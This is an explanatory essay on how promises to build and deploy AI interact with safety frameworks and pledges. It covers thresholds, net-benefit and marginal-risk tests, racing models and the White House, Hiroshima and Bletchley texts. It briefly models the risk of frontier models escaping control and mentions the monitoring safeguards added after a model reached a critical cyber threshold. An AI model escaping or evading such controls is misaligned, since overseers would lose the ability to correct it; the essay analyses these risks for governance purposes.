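# Promises to build and deploy AI inside AI safety frameworks and pledges

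## What is paired with safety, and why it might matter

In 2023 several AI companies made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Seven are precautions. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about dangers, guard unreleased models against theft, reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help people recognise AI-made images and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, and study harms such as discrimination. The eighth is a promise to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges", including climate change and cancer.

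Other documents of this kind also aim mainly to control the risks of advanced AI, but include promises to build it or allow its expected benefits to count in favour of releasing it. Critics suspect that this weakens the controls. Defenders reply that delay also harms people, such as a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed because a tool came late, and that an honest safety decision has to count those harms. Both could be right about different documents, because the wording that links benefits to safety permits much more in some than in others.

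### Pledges, safety frameworks and thresholds

A pledge is a voluntary public commitment by companies or governments, usually made jointly and with no legal penalty for breaking it. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Both mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

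Each company writes its own framework, and its executives or board approve it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). A pledge helped spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Most frameworks cover the same few dangers: models that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that act on their own in harmful ways.

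Safety frameworks rely on thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards, hold a model back or stop. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests before a release, using warning scores they set in advance. They report the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outsiders.

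OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger. A model reaches "High" in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The company must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. At that level OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. The company's leadership makes the decisions and may overrule the committee's recommendations.

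OpenAI went through this sequence in 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's tests could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal activities until it had added stronger safeguards, according to Security Buzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. The company restricted access to the strongest cyber tools and warned that the new safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it released the model broadly with strengthened protections, described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

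General release came 27 days after the first warning. The dates alone cannot show whether that was enough time, but they do show that, in practice, even the top threshold allows release under some conditions, and that much depends on what the committee accepts as "sufficient". *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often leave the level of risk they will tolerate implicit in actions such as restricting access or delaying a launch, rather than basing it on measured harm. A loosely worded threshold lets a company weigh benefits in its decision without writing them down.

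### Four kinds of sentence

Discussions of the pairing often run together four things that work quite differently. The example sentences here are invented.

| Term | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit statement | A sentence that says AI will do good but commits nobody to anything | "AI will help doctors find cancers earlier." |
| Capability commitment | A promise, inside a safety document, to develop, deploy or spread AI | "We will build frontier models and put them in people's hands." |
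| Net-benefit test | A rule that permits release when expected benefits exceed expected harms | "We will release a model if we expect it to do more good than harm." |
| Marginal-risk test | A rule that counts only the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose | "We will release a model if it adds little to the danger from models people can already get." |

A benefit statement is tone. Anthropic (2026) opens the web page for its framework with the belief that frontier models will bring "transformative benefits for our society and economy". Strike the sentence out and no rule changes. (It might still sway the people who read it, but that is a question about psychology, and nobody can answer it from the text.)

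Capability commitments are harder to classify. OpenAI begins its framework by committing to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". In principle, this promise could conflict with a safety threshold. But OpenAI names no model or date, so it could hold one model back for a year and still keep its word. Most capability commitments probably only set a tone until someone attaches a deadline, a budget or a legal duty to them.

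By contrast, a committee can apply the two tests and get an answer. They can be compared with an absolute limit, which forbids release above a fixed level of risk, whatever the benefits and whatever rivals do. Suppose a company scores the danger of a new model at 5 on some scale, and its absolute limit is 3. It holds the model back. Under a net-benefit test, it releases the same model, with the same danger score, if it puts the benefits at 6 on that scale. If a rival's model with a danger score of 4 is already on the market, a marginal-risk test counts only the extra 1, which may well pass.

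Real frameworks contain both tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which requires the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. xAI's framework also contains a net-benefit test, since it allows that for some releases the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It gives the reasonable example of a model with dangerous cyber skills that goes only to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers.

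The difficulty with marginal risk is choosing a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and finds that developers don't share one. If companies measure against each other's latest releases, every model can seem to add little risk while the total risk rises.

A competitor clause is a related provision that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but only if it judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, says publicly that it is doing so, and stays more protective than the rival. Such clauses can also raise safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company, in some circumstances, to matching rivals' protections when those are better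 than its own. Neither a marginal-risk test nor a competitor clause needs to mention benefits, but both often appear near discussion of benefits, so it is easy to confuse the effects of these provisions with the effects of that discussion.

### Three claims, and what would count against them

The worries about the pairing are that it shifts thresholds, obscures tradeoffs, and creates pressure to deploy. Any of these could be true without the others.

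If the pairing shifts thresholds, a developer stops later, or at a higher level of risk, than it would under a document about safety alone. Benefits should then appear in the release rule as well as the preamble, and companies that include them should loosen their thresholds more than companies that don't. At least one company should also have released a model because of its benefits when an absolute limit would have blocked it. If the claim is false, deleting every passage about benefits would leave the thresholds unchanged, and companies that never mention benefits would loosen theirs just as often.

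Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". By July 2026, Anthropic aimed to make the benefits of its models outweigh their downsides, and undertook to explain whether those benefits justified the risks. This change could support the earlier explanation, but Anthropic attributes it to its rivals' behaviour, which supports a different one. The wording of the policies is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

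The claim about tradeoffs is that the pairing hides what a company is giving up and what it gets in return. If so, a document that pairs safety with benefits should be precise about one and vague about the other. xAI's gives a figure of one in 20 for the risk but no figure for the benefit. Such a company would not say who gains, how much, or what would be lost in a three-month delay, so a reader could not work out how much risk it would accept in exchange. If the claim is false, companies that weigh benefits will publish both the risks and the benefits in terms an outsider can dispute.

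The pairing arguably makes tradeoffs clearer. An absolute limit leaves out what is lost through delay, and it can also give a company reasons not to disclose risk. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that it had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, though they also think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Paired documents should therefore be compared with the unpaired ones that companies would actually have followed.

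Pressure to deploy affects people more than rules. The written threshold may stay the same, but a committee in a hurry can apply it badly. If a promise to release AI creates this pressure, staff who want a launch would probably cite the promise, governments and customers would probably treat a delay as a breach, and testing time would probably shrink as the launch date nears. If it doesn't, nobody will bring the promise up, launches will slip as readily as they do where no promise was made, and haste will follow revenue targets and rivals' release dates.

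### Other reasons safeguards weaken

Commercial competition is the obvious alternative explanation, and companies offer it themselves. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's framework singled out its competitor clause as soon as it appeared. If competition is the real cause, we would expect companies to loosen their safeguards after rivals' releases, whether or not their documents mention benefits.

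Government pressure can push companies toward promising to deploy AI or toward limiting its deployment. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order entitled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that OpenAI published its own proposal for federal AI rules a day later. The timing and the order's suggestive title are thin evidence of pressure. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. This is worded as an absolute limit, though OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. If governments are the cause, several companies under the same government should change their commitments at about the same time.

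A company may also drop a precaution because it has learned that the precaution did little good. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six (or a fourfold growth in effective computing power, if that came sooner), saying that the shorter cycle had made teams prioritize frequent tests over better ones. Anthropic (2026) also presents its much larger rewrite of February 2026 as the result of more than two years' experience.

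Learning should sometimes lead a company to tighten its safeguards, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Astra tests and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as grounds for stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. If every lesson led to fewer obligations, learning alone would not easily explain the pattern. Learning and competition also overlap as explanations: a company can sincerely learn that competition has made a promise too expensive to keep.

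### What each kind of evidence can say about cause

A framework's text is good evidence of what a company allows itself to do, but poor evidence of why it wrote the rules and no evidence that anyone follows them. Version histories add the order of changes, which can rule out some causes. If a threshold was loosened before any discussion of benefits appeared, that discussion did not cause the change. But it is hard to identify what did, because there are only about a dozen frameworks, more than half of them from 2025, and laws, competitors and the models themselves were all changing in the same months.

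Conduct is better evidence, especially when keeping a promise meant giving something up, but companies control most of the record. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, and no standard audits. They also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. That is a reason to doubt promises in general, not specifically those that mention benefits.

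Older technologies have longer records, so historians can trace what happened when some of their regulators had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote a technology and to police its safety. The analogy is imperfect because those agencies judged other people's products, whereas an AI company judges its own. Experiments are best at showing cause, because a researcher can randomly choose which subjects hear about benefits or face a deadline, then compare the results. But the subjects are mostly people in other fields with far less at stake than a company deciding whether to release a frontier model, so how far the findings apply to AI companies is a matter of judgement.

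## How counting benefits changes a rule for stopping

Whether counting benefits changes when a developer must stop depends partly on arithmetic. Let p be the probability that releasing a model leads to a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and B the expected benefit, in the same units as L. For example, releasing a hypothetical model might have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 units, and an expected benefit of 20 units.

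| Rule | Release only if | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | p ≤ p\*, where p\* is the fixed limit (here 0.1%) | Hold back: 1% is ten times the limit |
| Net-benefit test | B > p × L | Release: 20 is more than 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 |
| Marginal-risk test | r₁ − r₀ ≤ m, where r₁ is total risk with the release, r₀ total risk without it, and m the largest increase allowed (here 0.1 percentage points) | Hold back if no comparable model is available; release if one is already out and total risk stays at 1% |

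Dividing both sides of the net-benefit test by L gives p < B/L. The test is therefore also a limit on risk, but the limit rises with the benefit. Here it is 2%, twenty times the absolute limit. If the developer decides that the model will do 40 units of good, the limit becomes 4% without any change to the policy's wording.

The developer may also be wrong about B. If it overestimated the benefit threefold, the true figure is about 6.7 units, less than the expected loss of 10, and it should have held the model back. An absolute limit on risk doesn't depend on B, but it still depends on p, which nobody can estimate well for a catastrophe that has never happened. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which they can test more reliably.

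Other industries do have numerical limits. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. For each plant, British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues point out that the common advice to ignore benefits above an unacceptable level of risk is about applying a limit, and that whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits. If flying were useless, even one crash in a billion hours would be too many. Much of the dispute is therefore about when to weigh benefits. A company that weighs them once its model is ready has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable.

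### Five developers with the same model

Now suppose that five developers have equivalent models, and that the total risk is 1% whether one of them releases or all five do. This could be roughly true of misuse, since a terrorist who already has one such model may gain little from a second. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that models whose files anyone can download add minimal risk if they only replicate cheap and accessible capabilities.

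Each developer applies the marginal-risk test. If it is sure that a rival will release, its own model counts as adding no risk, so it may release too. All five reason this way and release. All of them have followed the rule, yet the total risk is ten times the increase that the rule would have let any one of them cause alone. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

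The second stable outcome is that all five hold back. If four are holding back, the fifth would raise the risk from zero to 1% by releasing, which its rule forbids. Nothing in between is stable, because one release frees the other four to follow. A comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens a similar situation to a stag hunt. In that game, hunters do best by going after a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that the others will join in goes after a hare instead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting even when certain that the others will cooperate. Assurance that the others will cooperate can therefore solve a stag hunt, but it can't solve a prisoner's dilemma unless somebody also changes the payoffs.

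A developer should hold back if it sees more than a 10% chance that all four rivals will also hold back, because its release would then add more than 0.1 percentage points of risk on average. If the rivals decide independently, that threshold corresponds to about a 56% chance for each. Under a looser rule that allows an increase of half a percentage point, it rises to about 84% for each. The developer also needs assurance that its rivals will keep holding back. If each rival has a 2% chance of releasing in any given month, the chance that all four hold back for a year is only 38%. If one of them publishes its model's files, it can't reverse the release because, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall every copy.

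Counting benefits makes the second outcome harder to sustain. A developer that uses the net-benefit test would release this model even if nobody else did, because 20 is more than 10. The other four could then release under their marginal-risk tests, though their own policies never mention benefits. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identifies this possibility in Meta's framework, under which the company considers benefits when deciding how to release models below its top threshold. Other companies that compare themselves with Meta could lower their safeguards in response. This complicates any comparison between companies that count benefits and companies that don't, because the effect of counting benefits may appear among the companies that don't.

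The assumption that total risk stays at 1% is also doubtful. For misuse, Williams and colleagues explain, it holds only if bad actors know which model is riskiest, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Accidental harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users, and the danger of losing control of a model may too. If each of five models independently had a 1% chance of escaping control, the total would be 4.9%, and a developer that measured this correctly would find that its own model added nearly a full percentage point whatever its rivals did. Under the marginal-risk test, it would then have to stop. But the models may share flaws, in which case the fifth adds less. To find out, a developer needs information about its rivals' models and safeguards that it often cannot get.

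A fixed baseline would keep small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from baselines that include the riskiest models already available. Measured against 2023 technology, none of the five models in the example would pass, no matter who released first.

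### The case for counting benefits

Holding a model back can also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026) argues this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* about AI that would far exceed human abilities. He writes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that such an AI might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

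Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the AI has a probability x of killing everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people 60 years instead, the limit would be 33%. When he assumes that safety improves with time, he finds that some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years.

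Bostrom says the calculation counts only people who are alive today. He notes that if future generations also count, very long delays can be best, provided they make extinction less likely. The acceptable risk can therefore depend greatly on a moral choice about whose interests count. A company that uses a net-benefit test has made some such choice, even if it hasn't written it down.

 

A more modest argument is that a model can prevent catastrophes as well as cause them. Suppose the world faces a 5% risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. A new model would cut that to 3% by helping defenders, but add a 1% risk of its own. Releasing it would lower the total risk to about 4%, but an absolute limit of 0.1% on the model's own risk would forbid the release. A rule that ignores benefits can therefore leave everyone in more danger. But this argument justifies counting only reductions in catastrophic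 risk. A marginal-risk test that subtracts the attacks prevented would allow the release without weighing catastrophes against convenience or economic growth.

Drug regulation offers a precedent for weighing benefits against risks. Because all drugs can have adverse effects, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks, according to its *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Regulators may accept serious side effects in a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment, and are likely to accept less risk in a preventive medicine for healthy people. For opioid painkillers, the FDA also counts the harm to people who misuse a drug prescribed for somebody else. However, the maker has to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and the agency makes the decision. An AI company that applies a net-benefit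 test to its own model makes that decision itself, unless the law assigns it to an outside body.

### Who estimates, who gains and who pays

The lack of an outside judge matters even if every developer is honest. Suppose the true benefit of the model in the first example is 8 units, so nobody should release it. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of overestimating the benefit enough to release it anyway, the most optimistic one in effect decides for all of them, and the chance of at least one release is 67%.

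Self-interest makes such errors more likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström worries that the head of Anthropic is prone to motivated reasoning, more from glory and ambition than from money. That is an interpretation of one man's essays and is hard to test. Removing benefits from the rule would not remove the temptation, because a limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. A net-benefit test would need the same checks on its estimates of both risk and benefit.

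A developer can also estimate the risks and benefits correctly and still make a choice that is bad for everyone else. If the risk in the example were 3%, the expected loss would be 30 units against a benefit of 20, so the model should not be released. But a developer that kept 5 units of the benefit as profit and suffered only a tenth of the loss would expect to gain 5 units and lose 3 by releasing it. Bostrom's heart patient, by contrast, bears both the risk and the benefit of the operation and has agreed to it. Häggström wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Nobody could hold such a vote for every new model, so a regulator is the more practical substitute. The developer's conflict of interest is a good reason not to let it weigh risks against benefits alone, but it isn't a reason to stop weighing them altogether.

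It is harder to decide how large a loss a catastrophe should count as. The example uses 1,000 units. At 3,000, the original 1% risk would be an expected loss of 30 units, and the model would fail the net-benefit test. There is no agreed method for choosing between the two figures. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators borrowed an exchange rate between deaths and benefits from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefits. The researchers doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of scientific advances.

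Häggström thinks most people would refuse to accept even a small chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. But a strict ban on accepting any chance of catastrophe for any benefit would forbid almost everything, including delay when delay has its own dangers. A less extreme option is to treat a disaster that kills ten times as many people as more than ten times as bad. The Dutch nuclear industry permits an accident that kills ten people with a yearly probability of one in 100,000, but one that kills 100 people only with a probability of one in 10 million. The permitted probability is 100 times lower for ten times the deaths, whereas a proportional rule would make it only ten times lower.

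Regulators can also combine the rules by setting an absolute limit in advance, with benefits in mind, and allowing a net-benefit test only for models below it. The 1% model would not qualify for that test, so its 20 units of benefit would not count. Some industries already treat costs this way. Above an upper limit, no saving justifies the risk. In a middle band, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate.

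### When only some of the work can be measured

The analysis so far has treated each developer as a single decision-maker, but companies are made of people who respond to rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer wants two things from a worker and can measure only one. In the paper's example, a homeowner can easily check whether a building contractor finishes on time, but cannot easily write courtesy and attention to detail into the contract.

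The economists assume that time spent on one task makes time on the other more burdensome for the contractor, that the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage, and that a job done without care is worthless. Under these assumptions, a bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality, and the homeowner gets a worthless job on time. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

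In a less extreme version, the size of the best bonus depends on

B₁ − d × B₂,

where B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and d the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. (The full formula divides this by a term that shrinks the bonus when measurement is noisy or the worker dislikes risk.) Say that an hour of work on a model's capabilities is worth 3 and an hour of work on its safety is worth 5. If each extra hour on capabilities displaces 0.8 hours on safety, the result is −1, and a bonus for capabilities does harm. If it displaces only 0.2 hours, the result is 2, and a bonus makes sense.

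Managers can measure launch dates, revenue and scores on capability tests, but not catastrophes that their staff prevented. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, if a company's document calls for both safety and capability but the company rewards launches, staff should therefore neglect safety, especially where the two compete most for the same people and computers. On this theory, the document's wording matters less than the rewards, so a capability commitment is most dangerous when a bonus depends on it. Developers who say they need frontier models for their safety research are in effect claiming that capability work takes little away from safety work, or even that the two help each other. If so, the theory would favour larger rewards for capability.

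Paying staff for passing safety tests doesn't easily solve the problem, because they can learn to pass the tests without doing the work. The economists cite a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide exam to improve her own rating. They prefer to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or to restrict what workers may do when their performance is hard to assess. An independent safety team is an example of the first approach, and an absolute limit is an example of the second. But their theory assumes an employer who wants both kinds of task done and controls the rewards. An AI company's board can cancel a launch bonus, but it cannot stop customers and investors from paying for capability.

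### Racing against other developers

Competing with rivals adds another reward. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

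A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(e × n), up to the maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

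When a document pairs safety with capability, it matters who is supposed to provide the benefits. A hope that AI will cure cancer gives no reason to cut corners on safety, because a rival's AI could fulfill it just as well. But a promise that one company or country will lead is fulfilled only if that company or country wins. In the model, such a promise is dangerous if it raises enmity (e), while the hope for a cure might even lower it. Both statements may also have no effect, with profit and national rivalry setting the actual level of enmity.

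Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make the race more dangerous. If the same two fully hostile teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival won't risk slowing down. The five developers in the earlier example, by contrast, needed to know that the others were holding back. A company would struggle to assure them of that without revealing how capable its unreleased model is.

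The 2013 model does not include time, so it cannot show the benefit of going slower. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Gan borrows an illustrative scenario in which racing labs go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%, because safety research would have time to accumulate. These figures are not forecasts, and the result depends on assumptions about how quickly researchers learn to make AI safer.

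In Gan's model, if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, but could still race, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. So a document that demands more safety work without limiting speed could do some good but would miss most of what a common limit would achieve. A lab that slowed down alone would also achieve much less, since its rivals would slow only part of the way. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and in the model each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before.

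## Pledges by companies and governments, clause by clause

A developer is more likely to hold back a dangerous model if it trusts its rivals to do the same, and a joint pledge is one way to build that trust. Companies and governments have made several, starting with the White House commitments in July 2023. That October, the G7 issued a code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima code. Two days later, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England signed a declaration. Developers from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Summits followed in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

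The table compares what the signatories promised about building or spreading AI, how firmly they promised it, and whether any clause specifies which takes priority if that promise conflicts with safety.

| Pledge | Who made it | Capability commitment | Its place in the text | Strength of the verb | Which aim gives way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Frontier AI for society's greatest challenges | Last of eight items | Strong in the heading ("develop and deploy"), weaker in the explanation ("support") | No item settles it, though the preamble puts safety before release |
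| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments and the EU, addressing developers | Advanced AI for climate, health and education | Ninth of 11 actions | Medium ("prioritize") | The promise to build, if the risks are "substantial" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None, but favours rules that maximise benefits | Body of the declaration | Weak ("should consider") | Not settled |
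| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Frontier AI for the world's greatest challenges | Last of the opening list of practices | Strong ("develop and deploy") | The promise to build, if a company cannot keep risk below its own thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, without the US or UK | Encouraging deployment that helps workers and growth | Among the main priorities | Medium ("encouraging") | Not settled |
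| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international bodies | Wider access to AI | Throughout | Weak (voluntary cooperation) | Not settled |
| New Delhi company commitments, February 2026 | Foreign and Indian developers | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not settled |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | None reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not settled |

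### Item 8 and the text around it

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to make the White House commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in 2024.

The heading of item 8, a promise to "develop and deploy" frontier AI, is much firmer than the paragraph beneath it. In that paragraph, the companies "agree to support research and development" of frontier systems that can help with problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, but the word "deploy" does not appear. A company could support research by funding someone else's, and it could do everything in the paragraph without releasing a model. The companies also promise to support training for students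 and workers and to help citizens understand what the technology can and cannot do, which has even less to do with release.

The White House grouped the eight items under safety, security and trust, and put item 8 under trust, along with labels for AI-made images and public reports on models' limitations. The preamble treats work on cancer and climate change as part of a company's duty to "do right by the public". People may well trust a company more if its products help them, but those products also make the company money, so keeping item 8 requires much less sacrifice than keeping the other items under trust.

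None of the eight items settles what a company should do when building a model conflicts with making it safe. The closest is a sentence in the preamble that gives companies "a duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them". This puts safety first, at least in time, but the items turn the duty into testing and reporting. A company has to attack its own model and publish the results, but no result obliges it to hold the model back. The document sets no threshold, so item 8 could not have shifted one.

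A less conspicuous clause in item 1 may matter more. The item lists the dangers that testers should look for, including a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and adds that such skills "could also have useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include". This lets testers give some weight to benefits within a safety test. Item 8 concerns a company's work in general, whereas this clause bears on what to do when testers find a specific dangerous skill in a specific model. The reasoning is sound, since defenders need such tools, but the companies did not specify how much defensive value would be enough or who should judge it.

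### The objection to item 8

In 2023, a LessWrong commenter called the commitments good news overall but objected to item 8, which they read as an active commitment to build frontier models. They cared most about how capable the models would become, and doubted that the precautions in the other items would much affect whether a model of a given capability killed everyone. On that view, the companies had made seven minor promises and one important promise to do the wrong thing. The commenter most wanted companies to promise publicly to slow down, and considered the list a missed opportunity to get them to do so.

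The same commenter guessed that item 8 wouldn't change much in practice, because the other seven items are vague enough that any company that wanted to slow down could say it needed the time to fulfil them. This seems right, but the vagueness also lets a company in a hurry run a few tests, publish a short report and claim to have fulfilled them. If so, each company can do roughly what it already wanted to do, and neither the precautions nor the promise to build has much force.

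Another commenter largely agreed with the objection but replied that item 8 need not involve frightening general agents, AI systems that can pursue many kinds of task on their own. A program that detects cancer early is clearly not a general agent. The examples in a recent Google DeepMind post about climate change, which include forecasting the weather, predicting how animals behave and saving energy, are not general agents either.

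The reply fits the explanatory paragraph's examples better than it fits the rest of the document. Both the heading and the paragraph are about *frontier* systems. Under a scope clause, commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models that are more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. This clause may not apply to item 8, which names no particular model. If it does, a company could not fulfil item 8 with a weather-forecasting model, however good. The example of cyber threats also fits the reply badly, because a model that can find flaws in many kinds of software is probably good at programming in general. Astra, for example, reached OpenAI's top cybersecurity threshold but was not a specialised security tool.

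At least one signatory, OpenAI, was already aiming to build general AI. It republished all eight items on its website and presented its governance work as part of its "mission to build safe and beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Item 8 could hardly have been the reason OpenAI started building AGI. The more serious part of the objection is therefore about what the companies left out. Any of them could have promised to build less, or more slowly, which would have required them to give something up.

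### Hiroshima and Bletchley

A slightly altered version of item 8 of the Washington pledge appeared in the Hiroshima code within four months. The ninth of the code's 11 actions is to "prioritize the development of advanced AI systems to address the world's greatest challenges", with climate, health and education as the main examples. Companies made the Washington promise themselves, but the code was a request from governments, so a developer that never endorsed it had promised nothing under it.

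"Prioritize" could mean that a developer should choose medical research over, say, better advertising, or that such work should come ahead of other things in general, possibly including caution. The first reading is more natural, since the G7 presented the action as a way to direct AI towards the public good. On that reading, a developer would change what it builds but could still build fewer frontier models than before.

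Unlike the White House commitments, the introduction to the code says that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, and calls such risks unacceptable. A developer whose cancer-research model posed a substantial risk would therefore have to stop, regardless of how many patients the model might help. The limit is absolute in form, but the G7 did not define "substantial" or appoint anyone to judge it, so a developer that wanted to release its model could conclude that the risk was not substantial.

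The Bletchley Declaration, signed by countries including the United States and China, sets out what governments believe and intend to work on, and includes no promises by developers to build anything. It opens with AI's potential to improve human wellbeing, peace and prosperity, then warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

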